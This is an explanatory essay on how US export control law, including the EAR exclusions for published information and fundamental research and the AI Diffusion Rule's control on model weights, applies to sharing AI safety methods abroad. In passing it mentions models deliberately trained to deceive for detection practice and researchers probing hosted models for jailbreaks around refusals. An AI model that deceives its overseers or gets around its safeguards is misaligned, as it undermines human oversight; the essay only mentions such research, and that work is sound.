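# US Export Control Law and the Sharing of AI Safety Methods Abroad

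## How export control law reaches knowledge as well as goods

United States export control law is the set of federal rules on when a person may send goods, software or technical knowledge to another country, or pass them to a foreigner inside the United States. The rules apply to missiles, machine tools and computer chips, and also to research on AI safety, the effort to make artificial intelligence systems behave as their makers intend and to find out when they do not. Researchers share this work through papers, code and conversation, and the rules can cover all three. For example, suppose a laboratory in California has worked out how to train a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, and wants to share the method with a laboratory in Beijing that wants to use it. The California laboratory would first need to check whether US law restricts sharing the method.

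How export control law applies depends largely on how a method is shared, and AI safety methods can cross a border in six forms. The simplest is a written finding, such as a paper, report or long email, that explains the training method, the data it needs and how well it worked. A lab might also send code, such as the scripts that run the training, or an interpretability tool, a program for inspecting a model's internal activity to learn how it arrives at an answer.

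The data in a dangerous-capability test can itself contain sensitive knowledge. To find out whether a model would help someone build a weapon, researchers write a set of questions with an answer key, and a good answer key on nerve agents also teaches its readers about them.

The lab could instead share model weights, the learned numbers that, with the model's architecture, make up a working AI model. The model might be a small one that screens incoming requests, or one that researchers have trained to deceive so that others can practice catching it. The lab could also keep the weights on its own servers and let foreign researchers use the model over the internet. They would send it questions and read its replies, perhaps looking for ways around its refusals. Finally, an engineer could help a foreign team without sending any files, for example by joining a video call to talk them through a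 training run that has gone wrong.

### The statute, the agency and the legal categories

The main rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), parts 730 to 774 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Their legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, describes the chain of authority. ECRA empowers the President to regulate exports of technologies and other items, along with certain high-risk activities of US persons, and directs the President to act primarily through the Commerce Department. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the EAR, maintains the list of controlled items and decides license applications.

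Under section 730.3, as reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, the EAR cover purely civilian items, even though lawyers often call the regulations the rules on "dual-use" goods, meaning goods with both civil and military applications. So the California lab cannot exempt its method from the regulations merely by showing that it has no military use.

BIS sorts everything it regulates into commodities, software and technology, and uses the word "item" for any of them. Under BIS's *Definitions of Terms*, software is a collection of programs fixed in a tangible medium. Technology is the information that someone needs to develop, produce or use an item, or to install, service or rebuild it. This information can take any form, including drawings, formulae, manuals, a spoken explanation and whatever a visitor learns by looking at equipment.

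Because the definition ties technology to an item, some writing on AI safety falls outside it. An essay on why governments ought to regulate AI does not help anyone develop, produce or use an item, and information that is not technology is not subject to the EAR. A detailed recipe for training a model looks much more like technology, but the definition still fits it awkwardly because BIS drafted it with other products in mind. The definition lists "models" among the forms that technology may take, but a footnote in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a client note from the law firm Mayer Brown, dates the word's inclusion to 1996 at the latest.

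### The order of questions

BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* is the official guide to working through the regulations, with steps numbered up to 29. For a lab with a safety method to share, they come down to five questions:

1. Is the thing subject to the EAR at all?
2. Is it on the control list?
3. Does the plan involve an export?
4. Who will receive it, and for what use?
5. Does a license exception apply, or must the lab apply for a license?

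The first question is whether an item is subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the EAR cover every item in the United States and every item of US origin wherever it is, with some exclusions. For an exporter in the United States, the two main exclusions are items that another agency exclusively controls and information that has been published. If neither exclusion applies, the item is subject to the EAR, but many such items can be exported to most of the world without a license.

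US-origin items also remain subject to the EAR after they leave the country. If the California lab sends unpublished code to a colleague in London who forwards it to Beijing, the second transfer is a "reexport", and the EAR apply to it too. For most destinations, foreign-made software is also subject to the EAR if controlled US software makes up more than 25 percent of its value. The threshold is 10 percent for a few heavily restricted countries, and for some sensitive items any amount is enough.

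Other agencies administer related controls. The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover the weapons, technical data and military services on the US Munitions List. The Energy Department controls technology for producing special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, under 10 CFR part 810. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control administers sanctions, which restrict dealings with certain countries and with named people and organizations, so a transaction can be unlawful because of who the other party is. Where State or Energy has exclusive control of an item, that agency's rules apply instead of the EAR. But BIS warns exporters that they may sometimes have to comply with more than one program. For AI safety, the arms and nuclear rules matter mainly when a test contains real weapons knowledge.

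### Finding the item on the list

If the method is subject to the EAR, the lab must classify it. The Commerce Control List catalogs items that BIS considers sensitive enough to name. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and BIS's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart* explains how to read one. In 4E001, for example, the 4 stands for computers, one of ten categories that run from nuclear materials (0) to aerospace (9). The E stands for technology; a D would mean software, and the letters A to C cover equipment, test gear and materials. The last three digits indicate the reason for the control, and 001 falls in the range for national security (000 to 099). The list can change quickly. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added an entry for the unpublished weights of certain advanced models, and BIS's *Addressing Remote Access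 to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally removed that control in November 2026.

Most controls depend on the destination, so an ECCN alone does not usually determine whether an export needs a license. The exporter takes the reasons for control from the ECCN's entry and looks them up on the Country Chart, a grid with countries down the side and reasons across the top. An X in the cell means that the exporter needs a license or an exception. BIS illustrates this with an invented entry and a $10,000 shipment to Chad. The item is controlled for national security and anti-terrorism reasons. Chad has an X only under national security, but that is enough to require a license or an exception. One exception does not apply because it is limited to $5,000. Another may be available if the shipment meets its conditions.

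Many control list entries for technology cover only what is "required" for a controlled product, which BIS defines as the portion peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled level of performance. Suppose the list covers a product that runs at 400 MHz or more. Manufacturing techniques A, B and C together get a factory to 399 MHz, and adding D and E gets it to 400 MHz or above. Only D and E are "required" technology. This distinction could matter a good deal to safety researchers, whose documents often mix a safety technique with details of how a powerful system works. A control on the system's performance would then cover the details that produce that performance, but not a safety technique that adds nothing to it.

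Anything that is subject to the EAR but matches no entry falls into a residual class called EAR99. An exporter of EAR99 items does not need to consult the Country Chart and needs a license only if an embargo, a restricted recipient or a restricted use is involved. These rules are much lighter, so a lab has good reason to want its method classified as EAR99. That status may not last, because BIS can use a holding series of numbers, 0Y521, to control an item while it works out a permanent classification.

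The lab may classify its own method, but it bears the consequences of a mistake. It can also ask BIS, which must answer classification requests. However, a BIS classification is not a ruling that the item is subject to the EAR, and BIS tells exporters not to rely on it as one. So even after BIS replies, a lab with a novel kind of item may still not know whether that item is subject to the EAR.

### Exports, recipients and uses

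Sending an item out of the country in any manner, including by email, is an export. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is also an export, which lawyers call a "deemed export". A release happens when a foreign person inspects something that reveals the technology or source code, or receives it in speech or writing. The deemed-export rule covers source code, the form of a program that people write and read, but not object code, the form that a machine runs.

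Sending unclassified technology or software abroad, or storing it on servers there, is not an export if strong end-to-end encryption protects it throughout and the lab does not deliberately store it in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. But giving someone the password, knowing they will use it to open the file, requires the same kind of authorization as giving them the contents.

These definitions fit papers and code fairly well but fit a hosted model badly, since the user receives answers and never the model. Mayer Brown describes a June 2026 order in which the Commerce Department treated access to a hosted model as a release, contrary to BIS's own earlier advice on cloud software.

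An export may need a license because of its recipient or use, even if the control list does not require one. The EAR contain ten "general prohibitions". The first three depend on the control list. The other seven generally apply to every item subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items. They cover, among other things, embargoed countries, forbidden end uses, dealings with people whom BIS has barred from exporting, and proceeding with a transaction knowing that it involves a violation. Restrictions based on the recipient include BIS's Entity List, which names foreign organizations that need special permission to receive US items. Whether the California lab needs a license may therefore depend more on the Beijing lab's identity and line of work than on the content of the method.

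One prohibition goes further than the rest by restricting what US persons may do in support of weapons proliferation. BIS instructs them to check it even when the information they are sharing is public.

### Exceptions, applications and penalties

A lab that needs a license should look for an exception, which is a standing permission with conditions, before applying for one. One exception, TSR, covers some technology and software and requires a written assurance from the recipient. Exceptions mostly apply to license requirements that come from the control list, and they generally do not help when the obstacle is an embargo, a barred recipient or a forbidden use.

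If no exception fits, the lab applies to BIS for a license, and other departments take part in the review. The Advisory Committee on Export Policy decides by majority vote. A Commerce official chairs it, and State, Defense and Energy also have voting members, with Justice joining for encryption. Specialist groups examine particular risks. One of them, the Shield, is chaired by the State Department and reviews applications that raise chemical or biological weapons concerns. It can also review items that aren't controlled for those reasons if the destination or user raises enough concern. The Shield could plausibly review the export of a test for dangerous biological capabilities.

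BIS may return an application without a decision, for instance because an exception already applies or because Commerce has no jurisdiction. That can be a useful answer for a lab unsure whether it needs a license. If BIS intends to deny the application, it sends a letter giving its reasons. The denial takes effect after 45 days unless the applicant persuades BIS otherwise.

Each criminal violation of these rules can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, according to BIS's *Penalties*. ECRA's *Penalties* section in the U.S. Code reserves criminal punishment for people who act willfully, including those who attempt a violation, conspire to commit one or help with one. The civil provisions don't require willfulness, so an honest mistake can lead to a fine, although BIS may consider the violator's culpability and cooperation.

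The maximum civil penalty is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Agencies normally raise such figures every January, but Vought (2026), in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, told them to keep the 2025 amounts because a government shutdown had prevented the Labor Department from producing the price data needed. For a method that a lab gives away, the transaction may have little or no value, which would make the fixed sum the effective maximum. That sum applies to each violation, however, and a long collaboration could involve many. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Export Controls and Sanctions Regulatory Agencies Increase Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025) lists maximums of $127,973 under the separate nuclear technology rules and more than $1.2 million under the arms rules.

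BIS can also deny a violator its export privileges, which may be worse for an AI company than the fine. The denial can last for up to ten years after certain criminal convictions. A company under a denial order may not take part in any transaction subject to the EAR, and other businesses may not join it in one.

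## Published information and fundamental research

The California lab would not need to classify its safety method, look up the destination or apply for a license if the method fell outside the EAR. Section 734.7 of the regulations excludes published information, meaning information that anyone can obtain and pass on. Section 734.8 excludes the results of fundamental research, meaning research that scientists ordinarily publish and have not agreed to keep secret. Much of the AI safety research that crosses borders fits one section or both, and it does not have to come from a university.

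### Exclusions and license exceptions

Both sections are exclusions, which are stronger than license exceptions because the EAR do not apply to excluded information at all. A license exception permits the export of an item that the EAR do control, but only if the exporter meets certain conditions.

The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, which added the unpublished weights of certain advanced models to the control list, illustrates the difference. According to the copy of the rule in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents (*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025), one license exception let exporters send such weights to companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries. The recipient had to be outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, and it had to keep the weights in a facility that met specified security standards. Published weights needed no exception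 because the controls did not cover them. BIS's press release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), blurred the distinction by listing open-weight models among the rule's license exceptions while also explaining that they were not controlled.

The difference between an exclusion and a license exception matters most when the recipient is on the Entity List, because license exceptions are generally unavailable for listed recipients. BIS advises that the list's license requirements do not apply to a collaboration with a listed organization as long as the work remains limited to fundamental research. The exclusions for published information and fundamental research do not lift Treasury sanctions or the separate limits on US persons' support for weapons programs.

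### How information becomes published

Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the government's online text of the rule, unclassified technology or software is published when it is available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination. The section gives these examples:

- subscriptions that any individual may obtain or buy without restriction
- libraries and other collections that are open to the public
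- unlimited distribution at a conference, seminar or trade show that the interested public can generally attend
- public dissemination in any form, including posting on a public website
- submission of a manuscript or similar work with the intention of making it public if a publisher or conference accepts it

The words "such as" introduce the list, so other ways of making something public can also count. The rule does not require peer review or a minimum audience, and an article behind a paywall is published if anyone may buy it.

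Having a large audience does not make software published if its owner keeps control of it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the June 2026 order about hosted models, describes section 734.7 as a "plausible out" for the AI company Anthropic because the section covers widely disseminated software. That defense looks weak for the models themselves, since their many users never received the weights and could not have passed the models on to anyone.

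Two kinds of published material remain subject to the EAR. The first is encryption software controlled under ECCN 5D002, unless it is publicly available object code and the matching source code meets the criteria in section 742.15(b). This restriction on published material applies to software, so a paper about an encryption method follows the ordinary rule. Most safety tools do not have encryption as their purpose, but some might, such as a program that lets an outside auditor test a model on encrypted questions so that the model's developer never learns them. The program's developer would need to check the encryption rules before relying on publication.

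The other carve-out covers digital files for making guns. A file that is ready to load into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool to produce a firearm or its frame or receiver stays subject to the EAR even after someone posts it online. No similar carve-out exists for AI models or safety tests, but the gun rule shows that BIS can withdraw the publication exclusion from a kind of file it considers dangerous. Court rulings on computer code as speech may limit its power to do so. BIS mentions no change to either exclusion in its summary of the November 2026 rule, which removed the control on model weights.

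### Sharing a manuscript before publication

Scientists usually show their work to people abroad before it appears in print, and section 734.7 provides for this. It treats a work as published when someone submits it, with the intention that the information will become public if accepted, to any of the following:

- co-authors, editors or reviewers of journals, magazines, newspapers or trade publications, in the United States or abroad
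- researchers who are conducting fundamental research
- organizers of open conferences and other open gatherings

The work can be a manuscript, a presentation, a computer-readable dataset, a formula, an algorithm or "some other representation of knowledge". That last phrase probably covers the code behind a paper's experiments. It is less clear whether it covers model weights, which are a working product as much as a representation of knowledge.

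BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, an older set of answers, treats research intended for publication as fundamental research even if no journal ever accepts it. Under *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, another older set of official answers, a researcher needs no license to send a paper to the editors of a foreign journal, because the purpose is to have it published if the editors like it. BIS has since rewritten the definitions in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), but the current text leads to the same result.

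The manuscript rule covers only information that the author intends to publish. If an author attaches a confidential appendix for the reviewers and has no plan to release it, the rule covers the paper but not the appendix.

### Open code and open weights

Open code and open weights count as published because of how developers release them. A developer who posts a program or a set of weights on a public website, and lets anyone download it, copy it and pass it on, has distributed it without limit on the internet. Section 734.7 gives this as an example of publication. The result is the same whether weights are legally software or technology, because the exclusion covers both. (The Harvard essay considers them technology, citing the law professor Alan Rozenshtein.)

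The AI Diffusion Rule was consistent with this reading. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a sentence from the rule stating that the new entry for weights did not control any model "published" within the meaning of section 734.7(a). The law firm ArentFox Schiff explained in *The Parting Blow* that published software and technology are not subject to the EAR, so an entry on the control list cannot apply to them. The final sentence of the rule's security guidelines for overseas data centers also protected the intentional publication of weights, data or code. The rule's removal did not change the legal status of open weights, because the general definition of "published" that places them outside the EAR is still in force.

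*The Open Weight Paradox* treats every open-weight model as automatically published and names Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen as examples. This is probably right for most releases, but it depends on the license, because section 734.7 defines information as published only if there are no restrictions on its further dissemination. A license that forbids certain uses but allows sharing seems to meet this requirement, while one that forbids passing the weights on probably does not. It is also doubtful whether weights count as published when the developer must approve each applicant before they can download them, because the files are not freely available to the public. Section 734.7 does not directly address these partly open releases.

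Publication also covers only what the developer has released. If the California lab downloads an open-weight model, trains it further to refuse requests for help with weapons, and keeps the new weights to itself, only the original weights are published. Likewise, a developer who releases a model's weights but not the data or methods behind them has published only the weights.

One criticism of this arrangement is that developers lose control of model weights once they publish them. Khawam (2026) makes this point in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, but thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. *The Open Weight Paradox* argues that the publication exemption and two other provisions made the 2025 weight controls largely symbolic.

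The Trump administration has so far favored open release. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) reports that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, suggested in August 2025 that the United States opposed export controls on open-weight models. A year later, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that the administration had also exempted American open-weight models from its voluntary safety review of new frontier models. A future administration could take a different view, but it would then have to address whether weights are speech, which *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) describes as unclear.

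### Fundamental research

Section 734.7 offers little protection for a result that nobody has written up yet, but section 734.8 can cover it. BIS's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly, and for which the researchers have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Technology or software that arises during or results from such research is outside the EAR if it is "intended to be published".

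Results count as "intended for publication" to the extent that the researchers are free to publish them without restriction. The researchers do not need a detailed publication plan. A university team that is free to publish everything it learns can probably tell colleagues in Beijing about a failed training run, even if no one ever writes it up.

The definition of fundamental research comes from a Cold War dispute. In the early 1980s, the US government feared that the Soviet bloc was acquiring American technology through open science, and it used export rules to keep dozens of unclassified papers out of conferences that foreigners attended. In 1982, a National Academy of Sciences panel chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, concluded that much technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little.

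President Reagan responded in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). Under this policy, the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control of federally funded research, the funding agency should classify it, and should make that decision before awarding the grant or contract. A White House statement in the Reagan Library (1985) presents the policy as a response to widespread concern that efforts to stop technology leaks could restrain the exchange of basic science.

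The directive has a large gap because it bars restrictions on unclassified research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", and export control laws are statutes. Academics noticed this early. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported their relief at the directive but warned that a careful reading revealed a loophole.

Universities also objected to how the government applied the policy. *Militarily Critical Technologies List*, a news report from the 1980s, describes export rules under which university research would normally count as fundamental but could lose that protection if the university accepted specific national security controls on a government-sponsored project. The Council on Governmental Relations, an organization of research universities, complained that this appeared to violate NSDD-189, under which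 only classified research could be controlled. The current section 734.8 still has a similar condition, so the objection does not seem to have succeeded. The Defense Department later moved closer to the universities' position. The First Amendment Coalition, a free-speech group, reported on a memo in which Under Secretary Carter called classification "the only appropriate mechanism" for controlling fundamental research.

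NSDD-189 is a statement of policy for federal agencies, so a lab deciding whether it needs a license has to rely on section 734.8 instead. That section differs from the directive in ways that matter for AI.

### Whether company labs qualify

NSDD-189 deals with federally funded research at colleges, universities and laboratories, and its definition contrasts fundamental research with proprietary research and industrial development. Section 734.8 does not limit who funds the research or where it is done. One of its notes discusses what happens when "a researcher, institution or company" decides to restrict the results, which implies that company research can qualify. The older official answers state that the place of work makes no difference, although a publication restriction imposed by an employer or sponsor does.

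The arms regulations, ITAR, limit the fundamental research exclusion to accredited US institutions of higher learning, but under the EAR fundamental research can take place elsewhere. University guidance can give a different impression because it often covers both sets of regulations. The University of Hawaii describes a single exclusion under both, for research at an accredited US institution. The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* explains the difference.

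A company lab can therefore do fundamental research, but the word "ordinarily" leaves some doubt about which of its projects qualify. Section 734.8 does not specify whether to judge what is ordinary by the whole field, the company or the individual project. AI companies publish a lot of their alignment research (work on making models pursue the goals their developers intend) but much less about how they train their best models. A study of how a model represents deception would probably qualify, but a study of a safety technique built into the company's main training process would be harder to defend because companies usually keep such results to themselves.

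### How secrecy ends the protection

Once a company decides to keep a result proprietary, the result becomes subject to the EAR if it is the kind of thing they cover. If the restrictions later expire or the company lifts them, the work qualifies as fundamental research again.

A sponsor's terms can rule out the fundamental research exclusion from the start of a project. *Fundamental Research Exclusion Exemption*, guidance from the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, warns staff that they lose the exclusion if a sponsor or the government must approve publication, or if they accept limits on the citizenship of the research team. A university group studying a company's model should therefore check its contract for a clause allowing the company to veto the paper, because such a clause could make every unpublished finding subject to the EAR.

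Research can still count as fundamental if it goes through certain kinds of prepublication review. A review solely to protect patent rights is acceptable if it causes only a temporary delay. A sponsor may also review a paper solely to check that it does not inadvertently reveal proprietary information the sponsor gave the researchers. Scientists who work for a federal agency or a federally funded research center may go through their employer's normal review.

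AI labs often also review safety papers for details that would help people misuse a model. For example, a paper on defending against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals, may need to describe jailbreaks that still work. The patent and proprietary-information provisions do not cover this review. If the reviewers can block the paper or cut parts of it, its writers are not entirely free to publish, and the draft may be subject to the EAR until the lab clears it. A lab could argue that the work still meets the basic definition of fundamental research because a misuse review is neither a proprietary nor a national security restriction, but this argument is risky because freedom to publish "without restriction" is a separate test. A lab that checks its papers for dangerous details could therefore have less freedom to discuss drafts abroad than a lab that does not.

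The regulation is clearer about review by the US government. Work that researchers voluntarily submit to the government before publication counts as intended for publication when they release it in line with the review and any resulting controls. Government-funded work under specific security controls qualifies once the researchers have satisfied those controls and are free to publish. Such controls include a government right to withhold permission to publish and a ban on foreign participants. A general reminder in a contract that export laws exist does not count as one.

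### Results, inputs and equipment

Section 734.8 covers the results of research, but not technology or software that someone provides so that the research can take place. SLAC's *Fundamental Research*, guidance from a national laboratory in California, makes the same point about controlled technology and software that researchers use in their work. The University of Hawaii distinguishes "input data" from "output data" and notes that a sponsor's input may remain restricted to US persons even when the output is unrestricted.

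A project can therefore be fundamental research and still contain material that needs a license. The manuscript rule in section 734.7 partly solves this by allowing owners who plan to publish their knowledge to submit it early to people conducting fundamental research. The rule does not help with a trade secret that its owner shares with the project but does not plan to publish.

Neither exclusion applies to physical goods. A lab may publish every detail of an experiment and still need a license to ship the computer that ran it, if that computer contains controlled chips. Both sections do cover software. Scripts that a team writes during a study can be results of the research, and section 734.8 excludes them if the team is free to publish them. A commercial program that the team obtained to run the study is an input, not a result. The Berkeley guidance limits the exclusion to technical data,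 so a lab's compliance office may be more cautious than section 734.8 requires.

### Five examples

An alignment paper on arXiv, a free online archive of research papers, is published because anyone can download and share it. Its author may email it to the Beijing lab and explain what is in it. However, if the lab asks for training settings that the author left out, an academic who is free to publish those settings can probably rely on section 734.8, while a company employee whose employer treats them as confidential probably can't.

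Sending a draft to a reviewer in Beijing is also allowed if the reviewer is reading it for a journal and the author intends to publish. The information is not subject to the EAR, so the reviewer's location does not matter. If the journal rejects the draft, the earlier submission is still not a violation. A friend who comments on a draft is not a journal reviewer, but one of the exclusions will probably still apply if the friend is conducting fundamental research, or if the draft reports fundamental research that the author is free to publish. If the friend works on a commercial product and the draft belongs to a company that hasn't decided whether to release it, neither exclusion is a safe basis for sending it.

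If a company keeps a safety training recipe secret but describes it at a closed workshop for 30 invited experts, some of them from abroad, the talk does not publish the recipe, because the interested public could not attend. A confidentiality agreement would make this clearer, but the recipe would be unpublished even without one. Section 734.8 does not apply either, because the company has chosen to keep the recipe proprietary. If the recipe is "technology" under the EAR, telling the foreign experts about it is an export, even if the workshop takes place in California. That export does not necessarily require a license. If the recipe is EAR99, the company mainly needs to check who the experts are, where they come from and what they plan to do with it.

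An evaluation tool on a public code site is published if anyone can download and redistribute it. The company may point the Beijing lab to the page or send a copy of the same files, but it should first make sure that the tool does not contain listed encryption software. A repository that only invited collaborators can open is not published, even if it is on the same site. Many evaluations are published only in part. For example, a developer may release the program that runs a test but hold back the questions and answers to keep them out of other models' training data, where they would spoil the test.

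The last case is a study that a US team runs on a company's closed weights and intends to publish. If the team is free to publish, it may discuss the findings with a co-author in Beijing during the study. It cannot rely on section 734.8 to send the co-author the weights, because they are an input to the study. The company may review the paper only to check that the team does not inadvertently reveal proprietary information the company supplied. If the company can also block findings that would embarrass it, the team is no longer free to publish, and the exclusion is in doubt. The deemed-export rules can also apply when foreign members of the team inspect the weights inside the United States.

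### How much safety research is free to travel

There is a good argument that export control law does not restrict most AI safety research. Researchers post their papers online, and many also post their code, test sets and small models. All of this counts as published, with the encryption exception, so the EAR do not prevent them from sharing it with any country or with organizations on the Entity List. Section 734.8 extends similar freedom to unpublished results, and companies can use it too. A lab that wants to be certain can usually remove its method from the EAR by publishing it, without BIS's permission.

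A published paper may leave out what another lab most needs. It may explain in general terms how to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but to make the method work, a lab in Beijing may also need the training data, the exact settings and a record of what went wrong along the way. Companies have both commercial and safety reasons to keep such details secret. For example, a company that publishes exactly how it monitors its models for misuse also shows attackers what to avoid. Counting papers therefore overstates how much usable safety knowledge can be freely shared abroad.

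The objection is strong for methods that companies use in their own products, and weaker for academic work, where researchers are often free to share the missing details. It also exposes an awkward incentive to publish. The California lab can put a sensitive safety method on the internet, where the Beijing lab and everyone else can read it, and the EAR will not apply. If it instead sends the method only to the Beijing lab, under a promise of confidentiality, it has to work through the regulations and might need a license, even though the confidential transfer may well be safer.

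## Model weights as a controlled item: the AI Diffusion Rule and its removal

The exclusions for published information and open research do not help a developer that keeps its model weights secret. From January 2025 to November 2026, the weights of the most powerful secret models had their own entry on the Commerce Control List, ECCN 4E091. BIS created the entry in the AI Diffusion Rule, which it issued in the last days of the Biden administration and never enforced. The rule's details still show how BIS would control weights if a later administration wanted to try again.

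### What the entry covered

BIS defined the controlled item as the "parameters" of an advanced AI model, meaning any values the model learns during training. A model counted as advanced if training it took 10²⁶ or more computational operations. The count included later training, such as fine-tuning, but not the collection and curation of training data.

BIS used training computation as a proxy for a model's capability. It reasoned that more computation generally produces a better model when the design stays the same, and that developers know the figure because they budget operations before training. It also promised to consider better measures if any became available. It chose not to set the threshold lower because companies already stored the weights of smaller models worldwide and foreign developers offered similar models, so controlling those weights would have achieved little.

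A developer can estimate whether a model crosses the threshold with a common rule of thumb. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or piece of a word in the training data. About two of the six go into processing the token and four into working out how to adjust the weights. Suppose the California lab trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens:

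6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ operations

This is 10 percent below the threshold. If the lab then spends another 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations on further training, the total rises to 1.05 × 10²⁶ and the model exceeds the threshold. The entry did not distinguish between kinds of training, so this could happen even if all the extra operations went into teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests.

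A note to the entry excluded any model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the most capable open-weight model, as judged by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. If matching that model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the California lab's model, at 1.05 × 10²⁶, would not be controlled. The effective threshold was therefore either 10²⁶ or the number of operations needed to match the best open-weight model, whichever was higher, and the second figure would rise as open-weight models improved. When BIS issued the rule, it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

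The second number would have been hard to determine. Better training methods achieve the same capability with less computation, so the number of operations "needed" to match an open model depends on whose methods one assumes. A developer could ask BIS for a classification or classify its own model, relying on BIS guidance or on a technical opinion from the Energy Department and the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested models.

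### Modified models and safety methods

BIS did not control published weights. If someone trained an open-weight model further and kept the new weights private, the entry did not cover those either, as long as the extra training stayed within a limit. The limit was 2 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of the number needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher. If matching that model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations, for example, the limit would be 5 × 10²⁵. Even the minimum of 2 × 10²⁵ is ample for a research group that wants to teach an open model to refuse requests for help with weapons.

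The entry covered weights, not alignment methods. A paper on how to train a model to be honest contains no weights, and neither do training code, test questions or an engineer's advice. The California lab could have explained its whole refusal method to a foreign lab without exporting anything under 4E091, even if it had developed the method on a controlled model, though other parts of the EAR could still have applied. BIS came closest to regulating methods in the rule's security guidelines for overseas data centers. In AGORA's copy, these guidelines put "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training" in the same high-security class as advanced weights. But this was a condition on how certain facilities protected information, and it did not require a license to share a technique.

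Some safety tools consist of weights. One example is a small model that screens incoming requests, but training it takes far fewer operations than the 10²⁶ threshold. A harder case is an adapter, a small file of learned adjustments that changes how a large model behaves, for example by making it refuse more reliably. An adapter does not work without the large model. Training it takes little computation, but its contents are values learned during the training of a model that may be far over the threshold. On a literal reading, 4E091 probably covered an adapter for a controlled model, although sending one abroad would not give the recipient the model's abilities.

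### Who could receive controlled weights

The rule required a license to send 4E091 weights to any country, including close allies. The license exception for allied countries, called Artificial Intelligence Authorization, covered companies and other bodies headquartered in the United States or in 18 other places: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Eligibility depended on where the recipient's ultimate parent company was headquartered, so a French company could receive weights at a data center in Brazil under the exception, but a Brazilian company could not.

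AGORA's text shows that the exception's storage standards were demanding. The facility had to meet the government's requirements for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems, and an outside assessor had to confirm this every year. It had to keep the weights on devices that no other organization used, and limit the rate at which data could leave through any connection to them, so that an intruder could not copy the file unnoticed. The server area could have no windows. The operator had to vet its staff and deny unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the Chinese government or military.

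The lab would have needed a license for any recipient that did not qualify, and BIS would have started from a presumption of denial. In one passage, BIS said this presumption would apply to every application because even a single leak could be disastrous. Elsewhere, it promised a presumption of approval for the listed destinations. The regulation itself applied the presumption of denial only to end users with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, outside the listed places. The unlisted places included Singapore, India, Israel and Switzerland, as well as China.

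The rule also covered deemed exports, so showing controlled weights to a foreign person in California could require a license. The main exemption was for "permanent regular employees" of organizations headquartered in the listed places. This allowed a Chinese citizen with a permanent job at a US lab to work on its weights without a license under 4E091, but a visiting Chinese student did not clearly qualify.

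The rule also made weights above the threshold subject to the EAR if they were trained abroad on certain advanced chips or computers that were subject to the EAR. BIS believed that nobody could train a model of this size without such equipment, and had found that many foreign developers used chips made with US technology. A Japanese company that trained a large model in Tokyo might therefore have needed a US license, or an exception, to send the weights to India. The model would still have been subject to the EAR if the company had fine-tuned it on uncontrolled chips. BIS also warned US cloud companies to ask questions before helping a customer from outside the listed places train a controlled model, since they might be aiding an illegal export.

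BIS placed no new restrictions on user applications or on application programming interfaces (APIs), which let outside software send questions to a hosted model and receive its answers. BIS said this would let people around the world benefit from advanced models while the weights stayed in secure places. A foreign safety researcher could still have tested a controlled model's refusals over the internet, but not inspected its internal activity.

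Most of the rule concerned chips. It extended the license requirement for the most advanced AI chips worldwide, with broad exceptions for companies from the listed places. The strict rules for China and other arms-embargoed countries did not change. Buyers in the remaining countries could receive small quantities without a license, and larger ones under a national quota for 2025 to 2027 or by qualifying as approved data center operators. BIS intended the controls on chips and weights to work together, so that a country that could not obtain an advanced model's weights would also have trouble training its own model.

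### The case for and against controlling weights

The argument for controlling weights starts with how easily they can be copied. Developers need thousands of advanced chips and several months to produce the weights of an advanced model, but anyone who obtains the finished file can copy it with an ordinary computer. BIS gave the example of a terrorist group that obtains the weights once and keeps the model's abilities permanently. It also argued that controlling a model's other ingredients would be much less useful, because developers often publish their designs and supporting code, or competitors can work them out.

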